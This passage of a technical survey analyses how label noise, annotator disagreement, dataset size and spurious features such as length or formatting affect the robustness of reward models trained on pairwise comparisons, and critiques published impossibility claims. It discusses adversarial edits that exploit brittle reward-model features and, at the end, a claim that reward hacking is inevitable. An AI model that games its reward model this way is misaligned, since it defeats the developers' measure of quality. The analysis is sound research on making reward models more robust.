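In the million-feature task, the 76 comparisons become about 300 with 75% correct labels and about 840 with 65%.

*On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) gives a matching result for a broad class of preference models that includes Bradley-Terry. The estimated weight vector points in the direction of the true one but gets shorter as labels get noisier. The tolerable error shrinks in proportion to the vector's length, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of that error.

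The multiplier applies equally to standard and robust learning, so random errors don't widen the gap between them. It describes only averaging, and other learners could behave differently. In the million-feature task, a learner can tell 99.4% of the time whether two examples have the same correct label by multiplying their matching features and adding up the products. It could use this to find and repair most of the wrong labels. But noise can't make the task easier, because a learner with perfect labels could always flip some of them itself, so the lower bound for perfect labels still holds with noisy ones.

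In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's standard accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of the training labels were arbitrary. If an arbitrary label is wrong half the time, a quarter of the labels were wrong, on top of any errors already in the data. Accuracy fell by only 8.6 points even though, by the formula, the data had lost three quarters of their value.

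### Agreement between annotators

Nobody observes $q$ directly, but repeated labels give an estimate. If two labels for the same comparison are each wrong with probability $q$, independently of each other, they agree with probability $a=(1-q)^2+q^2$. Rearranging gives

$$2a-1=(1-2q)^2,$$

so the noise multiplier is simply $1/(2a-1)$. The agreement rate is always lower than the share of correct labels, unless $q$ is 0 or ½, and it is a mistake to read one as the other. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends correcting agreement for chance because the raw rate can make labels look more reliable than they are. When both answers are equally common, the usual correction gives $2a-1$.

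In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 sampled comparisons, above the 60% to 75% range the paper uses for comparison. If all disagreement were random error, 80% agreement would mean that 89% of labels are correct and that the multiplier is 1.7. Agreement of 60% to 75% would mean that 72% to 85% of labels are correct, with the multiplier falling from 5 to 2 across that range. The multiplier of 11 in the table requires annotators who agree only slightly more often than chance.

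Two people may also disagree because they want different things. Asking the same person twice removes that difference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared chatbot answers to their own questions and repeated 75 of the judgments three days later. They chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

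For the whole group, the formula gives 80% correct labels and a multiplier of 2.8. The multiplier is 2.1 for strong preferences and 5.8 for slight ones. With so few judgments, the 68% could easily be off by ten points. Some people may also have changed their answer to a tie instead of reversing it, in which case the formula overstates the error rate.

Measuring both kinds of agreement on the same comparisons would separate error from real disagreement. If two people's settled preferences match with probability $s$, then

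$$2a_{\text{between people}}-1=(2a_{\text{same person}}-1)(2s-1).$$

Suppose people repeat their own choices 80% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time. Then $s$ is 75%, so two people's settled preferences differ on a quarter of comparisons. More labels would average out the random errors, but no single score can match both people's preferences on that quarter.

Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of responses to images and text, three annotators judged each comparison. Better instructions raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75%.

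None of these figures can reveal an error that annotators share. If all annotators favor confident wording, they will agree with each other and with their own earlier answers. The language models used as annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which could mean that they are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

### How many comparisons developers have

The following sizes come from *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), *RewardBench 2* (2025), *Command A* (a 2025 report on a commercial language model), and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

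| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of the labels |
|---|---:|---|
| PRISM | 57,900 | People using chatbots |
| Skywork 80K | 77,000 | A selection from public datasets |
| Community | 137,000 | People using chatbots |
| Tulu 8B mix | 270,000 | GPT-4o |
| Command A, second stage | 350,000 | Human preferences and groups of models |
| Command A, first stage | 4 million | A group of reward models |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | Mostly AI models, guided by human-checked examples |

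The largest datasets depend on machine labels. The human-labeled ones also contain fewer judgments than comparisons, because developers often split one judgment into several comparisons. The 137,000 comparisons in Community come from about 45,800 turns of conversation, each with four responses. Comparisons that share a response are not independent, and Kadıoğlu and colleagues had to handle this dependence in their proof.

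At 68% agreement, 137,000 comparisons would help an averaging learner about as much as 49,000 with perfect labels. This loss, roughly a factor of three, is small compared with the range in the table, where the largest dataset is about 450 times the size of the smallest. Noise therefore worsens the shortage in premise 3 but isn't enough to cause it alone.

### When the accuracy bound has force

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues carries over once the strong and weak features are feature differences. The adversary has to shift each weak difference by $2\eta$. This takes a shift of $2\eta$ if it can alter only one response, or $\eta$ in each if it can alter both. With $p$ the probability that the strong feature matches the recorded label, the bound is still

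$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{standard error}.$$

For images, $p=0.95$ was a reasonable illustration. For human preferences, 0.75 is more realistic, and the multiplier falls from 19 to 3:

| Standard accuracy on recorded labels | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 85% | 45% |
| 90% | 30% |

At 75% standard accuracy the bound adds nothing, because robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy. The bound matters only when a model predicts recorded labels more accurately than is possible from the robust features alone, which requires the brittle features to carry information about the *recorded* label that the robust ones lack.

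Purely random errors can't give them that advantage. If a model agrees with the correct label in a fraction $A$ of comparisons, it agrees with the recorded label in a fraction

$$q+(1-2q)A\le 1-q.$$

Suppose robust features always identify the better response and annotators make random errors 25% of the time. A model using only robust features matches 75% of the recorded labels, and no model can reach 80% on new comparisons, so the table's lower rows describe models that can't exist. The theorem assumes that strong and weak features err independently, but a random annotator error makes every accurate feature look wrong on the same comparison.

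Random errors can, however, hide an existing tradeoff. Suppose a model that uses only robust features predicts the correct label 95% of the time, and a second model that also uses brittle features does so 99% of the time. If 25% of the recorded labels are randomly wrong, the models' accuracies on those labels are 72.5% and 74.5%, so a developer would see a two-point improvement. Measured against the correct labels, the second model's robust accuracy is at most 19%, compared with 95% for the first.

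Systematic errors are different because something in the responses predicts them. Suppose annotators choose the better response in the 70% of comparisons where the difference in quality is obvious. In the other 30% they choose the more confident wording, which favors the worse response half the time. Two reward models could learn from these labels:

| | Standard accuracy on recorded labels | Robust accuracy on recorded labels | Standard accuracy on correct labels |
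|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ranks by quality alone | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| Ranks by wording when quality is close | 100% | 70% | 85% |

The adversary here can change how confident a response sounds but not how good it is. Training for accuracy on recorded labels favors the second model, which is more brittle and worse at finding the better response. Premise 2 describes this situation, and biased annotators are enough to produce it. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would not remove it.

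In the regression studied by Javanmard and colleagues, the tradeoff depended on noise. The best compromises between accuracy and robustness there shrink all the weights by a common factor. This changes the size of the errors but not the rankings, with or without an attack, because both terms of the robust margin shrink by the same factor. That tradeoff therefore disappears when only the order of the responses matters.

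Random labeling errors can still interfere with adversarial training. In the simplified version by Chen and colleagues, a feature gets weight only if its average, after multiplying by the label, exceeds the adversary's shift. For example, a feature difference that averages 0.6 with correct labels gets weight when the adversary can shift it by 0.5. If 25% of the labels are wrong, the average falls to 0.3 and adversarial training drops the feature. On the mislabeled comparisons, training shifts the feature against the recorded label, which is toward the right answer, and treats that shift as an attack. Robust training could therefore reduce accuracy because the labels are noisy, even if accuracy and robustness are compatible.

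### Fitting wrong labels exactly

So far, noise has mattered because it blurs an average, but it can do more direct damage when a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that this can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples even if it is right almost everywhere.

In a simple version of their theorem, inputs fall into $K$ equally common clusters. Each cluster has one correct label and is small enough for an adversary to move any input in it to any other. If a single training example in a cluster has the wrong label and the classifier reproduces it, the adversary can move every input in the cluster onto that example. With $n$ training examples, the share of clusters without a wrong label is about

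$$e^{-qn/K}.$$

Take $n=57{,}900$, the size of PRISM, and $q=0.2$. With 1,000 clusters, practically every input is vulnerable. With a million clusters, only about 1% are.

Comparisons are probably closer to the second case. An allowed rewording keeps the meaning of the prompt and both responses, so it can't turn a comparison about ocean animals into one about tax law. A wrong label would therefore make the reward model vulnerable only on near-duplicates of the mislabeled comparison, and most new comparisons have no near-duplicate in the training data.

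Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. They proved that for any distribution on a bounded region, with enough noisy data, every classifier that fits the labels exactly has a robust error of at least 25%. The theorem can require an absurd amount of data. For MNIST's handwritten digits and an adversary who can change each pixel by up to 0.2, the formula gives more than $10^{784}$ examples.

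They also showed that the requirement can't be reduced much without further assumptions. For points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can fit every wrong label by making a tiny exception around each mislabeled point. It still has almost no robust error, because other points are too far away for an adversary to move them into these exceptions.

Real networks do much worse than that. Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on only 50,000 MNIST images and found that robust error rose quickly with label noise. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks make larger exceptions than necessary because of the kinds of functions they tend to learn. They give a two-dimensional example but leave the claim about neural networks as a conjecture. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves a related result in which fitting noise makes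 the adversarial error explode even though the true function is robust. If reward models behave like these networks, a fitted error could affect comparisons well beyond its near-duplicates.

Robustness also depends on which examples are mislabeled. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on human labels for CIFAR-10, about 9% of which were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on the clean labels, while random errors at the same rate reduced robustness more. People had mostly mislabeled unusual images, which had few other images nearby. Annotators of comparisons seem to be least reliable when two responses are close in quality. Such pairs may be common, so the result for images might not carry over to comparisons.

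#### Whether reward models fit their labels

Most developers stop after one pass over the data, though *RewardBench 2* cites several recent projects that used two or more. *Command A* reports that its reward models memorized so much that their performance collapsed on a second pass. In a single pass, each label influences the model only after the model has made its prediction for that comparison, and later updates may undo part of that influence, so the final model need not match every label.

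Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorization in small reward models trained on PRISM and Community. They trained each model 25 times on different subsets, so that each comparison was included in 20 runs and left out of five. They compared how confidently the models chose the preferred response when the comparison was included and when it was left out. Models usually did better on comparisons they had trained on, and by the end of training they had learned most of them. But large differences were rare, because the models ranked many comparisons correctly without having seen them.

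The models fitted comparisons with a strong human preference much more closely than those with a weak one. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since they would want a model to learn general rules for easy cases and memorize hard ones. The pattern may both help and hurt robustness. Wrong labels are probably most common among weak preferences, so the models fit those errors less. But the models did memorize exceptions to their general tendencies, such as cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal.

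An exact fit would be especially harmful for comparisons because most pairs of responses get only one label. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third response's lead over the first grows, so a complete fit makes that lead infinite. They propose gradually replacing each label with the model's estimated probability, which limits the influence of rarely compared pairs.

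Sanyal and colleagues found that adversarially trained image classifiers failed to fit some mislabeled images, but also some unusual images with correct labels. They argue that this partly explains why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. Adversarial training might similarly keep a reward model from fitting uncommon but sincere preferences.

### Published bounds for learning from comparisons

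Researchers have proved many results about how many comparisons a reward model needs, nearly all without an adversary. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a linear reward on $d$ fixed features under the Bradley-Terry model. If $v$ is the difference between the fitted and the true weights, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out a small correction term,

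$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (v^\top z_i)^2}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-R}+e^{R}}.$$

The left side is the typical error in the score gap on the training comparisons, $C$ is a constant, and $R$ limits the size of the scores. The number of comparisons needed for a given error grows in proportion to $d$. It also grows quickly with $R$, since $1/\gamma^2$ is about 26 when $R=1$ and about 490 when $R=3$. When one response is far better than another, nearly every annotator prefers it, so the labels carry little information about the size of the gap.

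The bound controls errors along directions in which the training responses differ. An adversary may use others. Writing $\hat w$ for the fitted weights and $w_*$ for the true ones, the robust margin satisfies

$$y\hat w^\top z-k\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1\;\ge\;\underbrace{y w_*^\top z-k\varepsilon\|w_*\|_1}_{\text{margin of the true reward}}-\underbrace{|v^\top z|}_{\text{ordinary error}}-\underbrace{k\varepsilon\|v\|_1}_{\text{error an adversary can exploit}}.$$

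The last term can be as large as $k\varepsilon\sqrt{d/\lambda}$ times the typical error in Zhu and colleagues' bound, where $\lambda$ measures how much the training comparisons vary along their least varied direction. By this estimate, keeping the term small takes a number of comparisons proportional to $d^2/\lambda$ instead of $d$. This is only an upper bound, and a more careful analysis might show that far fewer are enough.

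If the true reward has a large robust margin and the comparisons cover every direction, both error terms in the inequality vanish as data accumulate. Ordinary training then eventually becomes robust without adversarial examples. This assumes that human preferences follow a linear reward on the given features, which may not hold if annotators make systematic errors.

Other results replace the number of features with different measures of difficulty. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) bounds the share of pairs that a fitted reward puts in the right order. Up to constants, for every threshold $t>0$,

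$$\text{ranking accuracy}\ge P\big(\text{true score gap}\ge t\big)-\frac{C_n}{t^2\lambda_{\text{conn}}},$$

where $C_n$ shrinks as the number of comparisons grows and $\lambda_{\text{conn}}$ measures how well the comparisons connect different responses. A dataset full of near-ties, or one split into groups that annotators never compare with each other, needs many more comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses the same two quantities to study which responses developers should put in front of annotators. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves sharper bounds for neural networks when preferences are clear.

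Worst-case formulas can also be too pessimistic. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a medical study that trained a network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among 80 images. On new images, the network scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a lower bound in 2023. For some linear rewards, every method chooses responses whose quality falls short of the best by at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds based on a quantity similar to the VC dimension. Neither result includes a perturbation set.

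The closest result on robustness is for contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar inputs similar internal representations. Its loss depends on the difference between two similarity scores, much as a reward model's loss depends on the difference between two rewards. *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Zou and Liu, 2023) bounds the robust error of such models for linear functions and deep networks. Its theorems show how much data is enough but not how much is necessary, and they involve no human preferences.

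Premise 3 rests on an analogy, because no one appears to have proved a robust lower bound for learning realistic human preferences. The bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers comparisons whose feature differences follow the Gaussian model, which is an assumption about the features rather than a finding about people or language.

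## When more comparisons do not help

Collecting more comparisons would eventually remove brittleness that came only from a shortage of them. A stronger argument holds that ordinary training keeps relying on the wrong features however much data it gets. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) supports this argument with a theorem and several experiments. It covers spurious features, such as length or politeness, and failures that come from a change in the data, not from a small edit to a response. The theorem still matters for premise 2, which is about the features that accurate training will keep.

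### Two sources of spurious weight

Moya and colleagues divide a response's features into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones. They assume that changing only spurious features would not change anyone's preference. Their model scores a response with a weighted sum of both kinds of features. They mainly analyze direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their results also cover linear reward models because these use the same logistic loss as DPO.

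As before, $z$ is response A's features minus B's and $y$ is the label, so $yz$ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's. Define

$$\mu=\mathbb E[yz],\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[zz^\top].$$

When score gaps are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line, $\sigma(s)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac s4$. With unlimited data, the weights that minimize the loss then satisfy $\Sigma w=2\mu$. For one causal and one spurious feature, each scaled to a mean square of 1 and with correlation $\rho$ between them, the spurious weight is

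$$w_s=\underbrace{\frac{2\mu_s}{1-\rho^2}}_{\text{mean bias}}-\underbrace{\frac{2\rho\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}}_{\text{correlation leakage}}.$$

Mean bias arises when preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average. For example, if they tend to be longer, the first training step gives length a positive weight. Correlation leakage arises when the two features vary together, so the weight on one affects the best weight on the other. According to the theorem, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either $\mu_s$ or $\rho$ is nonzero.

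Moya and colleagues then ask what happens when the model meets different data after training. Let $J_Q(w)$ be the average log-probability that weights $w$ give to the correct labels in deployment. Let $\hat w$ be the weights fitted to $n$ comparisons, $w_P$ the weights that unlimited training data would give, and $w_Q$ the best weights for deployment. Then

$$J_Q(w_Q)-J_Q(\hat w)=\underbrace{J_Q(w_Q)-J_Q(w_P)}_{\text{shift term}}+\underbrace{J_Q(w_P)-J_Q(\hat w)}_{\text{estimation term}}.$$

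More training data shrinks the estimation term, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but does not change the shift term. If the causal averages stay the same, the move to deployment changes $J$ by about $w_s/2$ times the change in $\mu_s$. A model that rewards length therefore does worse when good answers stop being longer than bad ones.

This division of the error is an identity, so it holds for any model. It shows that more data can't remove the shift term, but how large that term is depends on whether $w_s$ really stays away from zero.

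### When the two sources cancel

An appendix defines "generically" as outside a set of problems with measure zero. If someone picked $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ independently at random, the two terms in $w_s$ would almost never be equal. In real data, though, the annotators' choices determine $\mu$. Suppose they follow a Bradley-Terry model that depends only on the causal feature, with weight $a$. Then

$$\mathbb E[y\mid z]=2\sigma(az_c)-1\approx\frac{az_c}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu_c\approx\frac a2,\quad \mu_s\approx\frac{a\rho}{2}.$$

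Substituting these into the formula gives

$$w_s=\frac{a\rho-\rho a}{1-\rho^2}=0,\qquad w_c=\frac{a-\rho^2a}{1-\rho^2}=a.$$

For example, when $a=0.5$ and $\rho=0.8$, mean bias contributes +1.11 to the spurious feature's weight and correlation leakage contributes −1.11. Each is more than twice the size of the true causal weight, but they cancel, so the spurious feature's weight is zero.

The same happens with any number of features. If the true weights are $w_*$, then $\mu\approx\tfrac12\Sigma w_*$, and solving $\Sigma w=2\mu$ returns $w_*$, whose spurious entries are zero. The result doesn't depend on the straight-line approximation either. The exact gradient of the average loss is

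$$\mathbb E\big[(\sigma(w^\top z)-\sigma(w_*^\top z))\,z\big],$$

which is zero at $w=w_*$. The loss is convex, so there is no other minimum unless some features are redundant.

Mean bias and correlation leakage are therefore linked. When quality correlates with length and annotators care only about quality, preferred responses are longer on average by exactly the amount that makes the terms cancel. Quality and length could correlate positively without mean bias only if annotators disliked length at equal quality, and length would then get a negative weight.

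In general, the approximate spurious weights are zero when

$$\mu_s=\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c,$$

where the subscripts pick out the causal and spurious blocks. In words, the preferred response's average advantage in spurious features is no more and no less than its causal advantage would predict. A lasting spurious weight requires the spurious features to help predict the label even after the model has used the causal ones. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues similarly needed weak features that carry information the strong one lacks.

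The theorem is correct as stated, but its exceptional set includes the case developers assume when they fit a Bradley-Terry model to features that capture quality. Moya and colleagues note that their theory doesn't require Bradley-Terry annotators and depends only on the statistics of feature differences. This makes the theorem broader, but it also means that a correlation between quality and length is not enough to make a reward model's reliance on length permanent.

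### Spurious weight that fades slowly

Even if the optimal spurious weight is zero, training can stop before the weight reaches zero. Under the same approximation with $\rho=0.9$, gradient descent starting from zero weights first raises the spurious weight to 40% of the true causal weight, then lowers it. Measured from the start of training, the spurious weight takes about 14 times as long to fall below 5% as to reach its peak. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, where features are correlated and labels depend only on the causal ones, the spurious weights also overshoot and then drift downward.

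Training a reward model for a single pass could stop when this reliance is near its peak. A larger dataset would lengthen that pass and eventually remove the reliance.

Sampling error has a similar effect. Estimating the spurious weight to a given precision takes about $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many comparisons as it would without correlation, which is 50 times as many at $\rho=0.99$. A developer with a small dataset could therefore find that the reward model relies heavily on length, even though unlimited data would remove that reliance. This is the same data shortage as in premise 3.

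### Causes that more data cannot remove

A permanent spurious weight needs some further cause. Moya and colleagues' appendices describe how they generated the data for each experiment, and most of the setups contain one:

| Experiment | How the labels arise | Possible cause of lasting reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, general description | A Bradley-Terry model that also uses spurious features | Biased annotators |
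| Linear model without annotators | Researchers draw the differences between preferred and rejected items directly | A spurious feature tied to the label itself |
| Neural network | Noisy choices based on a hidden quality score | Causal features that measure quality badly |
| Hotel recommendations | The better hotel always wins | A label rule that doesn't fit the model |
| Reward model with five items | A Bradley-Terry model that uses only causal features | Comparisons that never separate two features |

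Biased annotators are the simplest case. If the spurious feature influences their choices with weight $b$, the model learns $w_s=b$, and more labels from them only make that estimate more precise. A feature can also correlate with the label without influencing the annotators, for example if the software that stores the comparisons formats chosen and rejected responses differently.

In the five-item experiment, whenever two items differ in one particular causal feature, they also differ in the spurious feature. The true weight on that causal feature is 0.1, but the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. A weight of 0.1 on the causal feature alone fits them as well as 0.05 on each. Repeating the same comparisons cannot separate the two weights, but adding a pair that differs in only one of the two features could. The theorem excludes this case by requiring $\Sigma$ to be invertible.

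A reward model with the wrong functional form can learn to reward a feature that annotators ignored. Suppose annotators judge only quality and choose the better response 75% of the time, however large the difference in quality. Suppose also that the better response always contains a certain stock phrase and the worse one never does. The log-odds of the label are then always 1.10 in favor of the response with the phrase. A linear Bradley-Terry model fits this perfectly by giving the phrase a weight of 1.10 and quality a weight of zero. The phrase fits the labels better than the quality score does because the annotators' choices didn't become more consistent as the quality gap grew.

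One of the linear experiments is hard to reconcile with the cancellation. According to its table of settings, the labels depend only on the causal features, and the correlation between causal and spurious features is 0.75. By the algebra above, reversing that correlation should make no difference, but when Moya and colleagues reversed it, accuracy stayed just below chance with up to 50,000 training examples. The experiment also limits the size of the weights, which could leave some weight on the spurious features, but probably not enough to push accuracy below chance. In the general description of the linear data, the labels depend on the spurious features as well, which could explain the result.

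#### A neural network that prefers the better measurement

The neural network experiment gives the best evidence that a model can keep relying on spurious features as the dataset grows. Each item has a hidden quality score, and a simulated annotator prefers the better of two items with a probability that depends on the quality gap. The network's only input is a scrambled mixture of causal and spurious features.

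Moya and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons, then tested it with the spurious correlations reversed. Accuracy stayed near 25% at every training size. The network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it.

The settings suggest that this happens because one of the spurious features, a shortcut, measures quality much better than all ten causal features together. Each causal feature equals the quality score plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the average of all ten measures quality with an error of about 0.32, if the noise is independent. The shortcut appears to equal six times the quality score plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, so dividing it by six gives quality with an error of only 0.025.

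The simulated annotator's randomness limits standard accuracy to about 72%. If the test labels share that randomness, a network that used only the shortcut would score about 27% under reversal, close to the observed plateau. A network that used only the causal features would score about 71% with or without the reversal. In that case, the trained network has lost almost all its robustness for a gain of roughly one point in standard accuracy, much as premise 2 predicts.

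Real reward models could easily face this problem. A small language model can easily detect whether a long proof is neatly formatted but struggles to judge whether it is correct. If formatting tracks correctness more closely than the model's own assessment of the argument does, training for accuracy will make the model rely on formatting, even when annotators judged only correctness. The remedy is a model that is better at checking proofs, since more comparisons would not remove the reliance on formatting.

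An earlier study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), found similar failures in simulated control tasks. Its reward models had very low error on held-out comparisons, but policies trained on them performed poorly because optimization drove the policies into situations unlike the training data. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and missing information about the state all made the problem worse. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set has the same correlations, so accuracy on it can't show which features the model relies on.

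### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy they call tie training. A developer adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features and labels each pair at random.

Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model scores one 2 points higher because it is longer. With a random preference label, the average loss is 1.13, compared with 0.69 if the model scored them equally. Training on such ties therefore pushes the gap toward zero. Only the spurious weights need to change, because the two responses already have equal causal features.

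Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary comparisons in the mixture, $\lambda_0$ the mean square of each spurious difference in those comparisons, and $\sigma^2$ its mean square in the ties. In the simplest case, where a single spurious feature is uncorrelated with the causal ones, the new weight is $2\alpha\mu_s/(\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2)$, compared with $2\mu_s/\lambda_0$ before. The ratio is

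$$\frac{\text{spurious weight with ties}}{\text{spurious weight without ties}}=\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0+(1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

If 30% of the pairs are ties and $\sigma^2$ is five times $\lambda_0$, the weight falls to 32% of its former size. Moya and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most this large when there are several correlated features, assuming also that adding ties doesn't strengthen the combined pull of the two sources. Their linear simulations matched the formula closely. In the neural network, using ties for a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy under reversal from about 25% to 70%, but only once the training set was fairly large.

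They also tested tie training on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to choose the better of two hotels for a traveler. Price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities determined the right answer. Street number, building age, lobby size and similar details did not, but they tracked quality almost perfectly in the 5,000 training comparisons. The table shows accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation, with none, and with the correlation reversed:

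| Training data | Same correlation | None | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious details | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties that differ greatly in spurious details | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The two kinds of ties added the same amount of data, so extra data alone doesn't explain why their results differ. In a separate set of runs, making 10% of the pairs ties raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points. The model's scores in the bottom row still differ, so it doesn't completely ignore the spurious details.

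The fall from 92% to 64% shows that ordinary training can produce heavy reliance, but it is little evidence of what would happen with unlimited data. The model made one pass over a small dataset, and Moya and colleagues report no hotel run with more ordinary comparisons. Some of the reliance may also predate the comparisons, since many real guests care whether a hotel is old or recently renovated, and a language model has probably encountered this in its earlier training text.

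Tie training requires knowing which responses are equally good, and the original comparisons don't include that information. The labels for ties must be random, because an annotator who favors long answers would pick the longer response and reinforce the bias. Asking annotators which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better has the same weakness, because a small bias can determine their choice.

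Annotators can also misjudge what counts as a tie. When it takes careful review to establish that two responses are equal, ties can reduce the influence of features that fool a hasty reader, but not of features that also fool the careful reviewer. Developers do not need to know every spurious feature in advance, though, because any feature that differs between tied responses loses weight.

The hotel result also counters part of the argument that the tradeoff is inevitable. Standard accuracy didn't fall when the model relied less on spurious details, so accuracy in this task didn't depend on keeping them. With the same loss function and language model, a modest change to the data made the model much more robust.

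### Claims that the necessary data are out of reach

The proofs in other papers support much less than their headline claims that learning robustly from human feedback is impossible or takes an infeasible amount of data.

#### Two worlds with different correct answers

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, imagines two possible worlds whose correct answers differ on a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts. In the proof, labels on those prompts favor a given answer with probability $½+\varepsilon$ in one world and $½-\varepsilon$ in the other. Labels on all other prompts are coin flips. A learner who guesses the wrong world loses an average reward of $\gamma$. After $n$ comparisons, the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

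$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa},\qquad \kappa=4\varepsilon\,\operatorname{artanh}(2\varepsilon)\approx 8\varepsilon^2.$$

The paper calls this a "finite sample impossibility", but the bound shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. If 1% of prompts are affected and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound implies that reducing the loss to 1% of $\gamma$ takes at least about 4,000 comparisons. A simple majority vote in the same paper does it with about 23,000. Both numbers are smaller than the number of comparisons in PRISM, the smallest dataset in the earlier table.

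The majority vote uses an oracle that flags the affected prompts. The number of comparisons the vote requires grows with $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, as the lower bound does. The two results therefore don't show that a learner without the oracle needs many more comparisons, although Gaikwad presents the oracle as the way past the barrier.

The paper's written definition of the labels also differs from the one in its proof. Under the written definition, labels favor the *truly better* answer with probability $½+\varepsilon$ in one world and $½-\varepsilon$ in the other. With only two answers, the better one is A in the first world and B in the second, so A wins with probability $½+\varepsilon$ in both and the data has the same distribution. The learner then cannot tell the worlds apart from any number of comparisons, with or without the oracle, and the loss in the worse world never falls below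 $\gamma/2$.

Under that reading the result is an impossibility, but it follows directly from an assumption about annotators, the same one made in the biased-annotator case. If people are wrong more often than right on some prompts, and their labels are the only evidence about those prompts, we can't detect the error from the labels.

#### The alignment trilemma

In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF faces an "Alignment Trilemma", in which no system can represent diverse human values, resist adversarial changes and remain computationally feasible all at once. Their central claim is that the number of operations needed for high levels of both representation and robustness grows at least as fast as $2^{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the context. At $d=50$, that factor alone is about $10^{15}$.

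The abstract claims a proof, but the paper gives definitions, an informal statement of the trilemma and a list of complexity estimates, and does not derive the exponential bound. Its limitations section describes the estimates as "complexity sketches" that may be too high in particular settings, and acknowledges the lack of empirical validation.

The definitions don't seem to require exponential resources. In the paper, a policy counts as representative if the system's estimate of its average value across the population is accurate to within $\varepsilon$. For one policy with values between 0 and 1, a random sample of about 18,000 people is enough to estimate that average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. Estimating the values of many policies at once would take a larger sample. But a policy that half the population loves and the other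 half hates could meet this definition, so the definition doesn't capture the concern for minorities that motivates the paper.

Robustness has a similar problem. The text describes worst-case perturbations, but the formula requires good performance on all but a fraction $\delta$ of randomly drawn perturbations. Random testing can check this requirement. For $\delta=0.001$, about 3,000 tests without a failure would be good evidence that it is met. The theorems of Schmidt and colleagues concern an adversary who searches for the worst change, a much harder standard.

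Sahoo and colleagues also estimate that global representation needs $10^7$ to $10^8$ samples. At Lambert's prices, that many human comparisons would cost between ten million dollars and more than a billion. This is a serious practical obstacle, but the number of samples is far from exponential. For model classes with finite VC dimension, Hanneke and Shaeiri's rates also mean that robustness alone can't make the required number of examples grow exponentially, though computation might still be a barrier.

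#### Rare situations

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication people and AI systems need to reach approximate agreement on many objectives. It proves a lower bound that even agents with unlimited computing power cannot avoid once there are enough objectives or participants. It also concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" with large task spaces and finite samples, because the samples include too few rare, high-loss situations.

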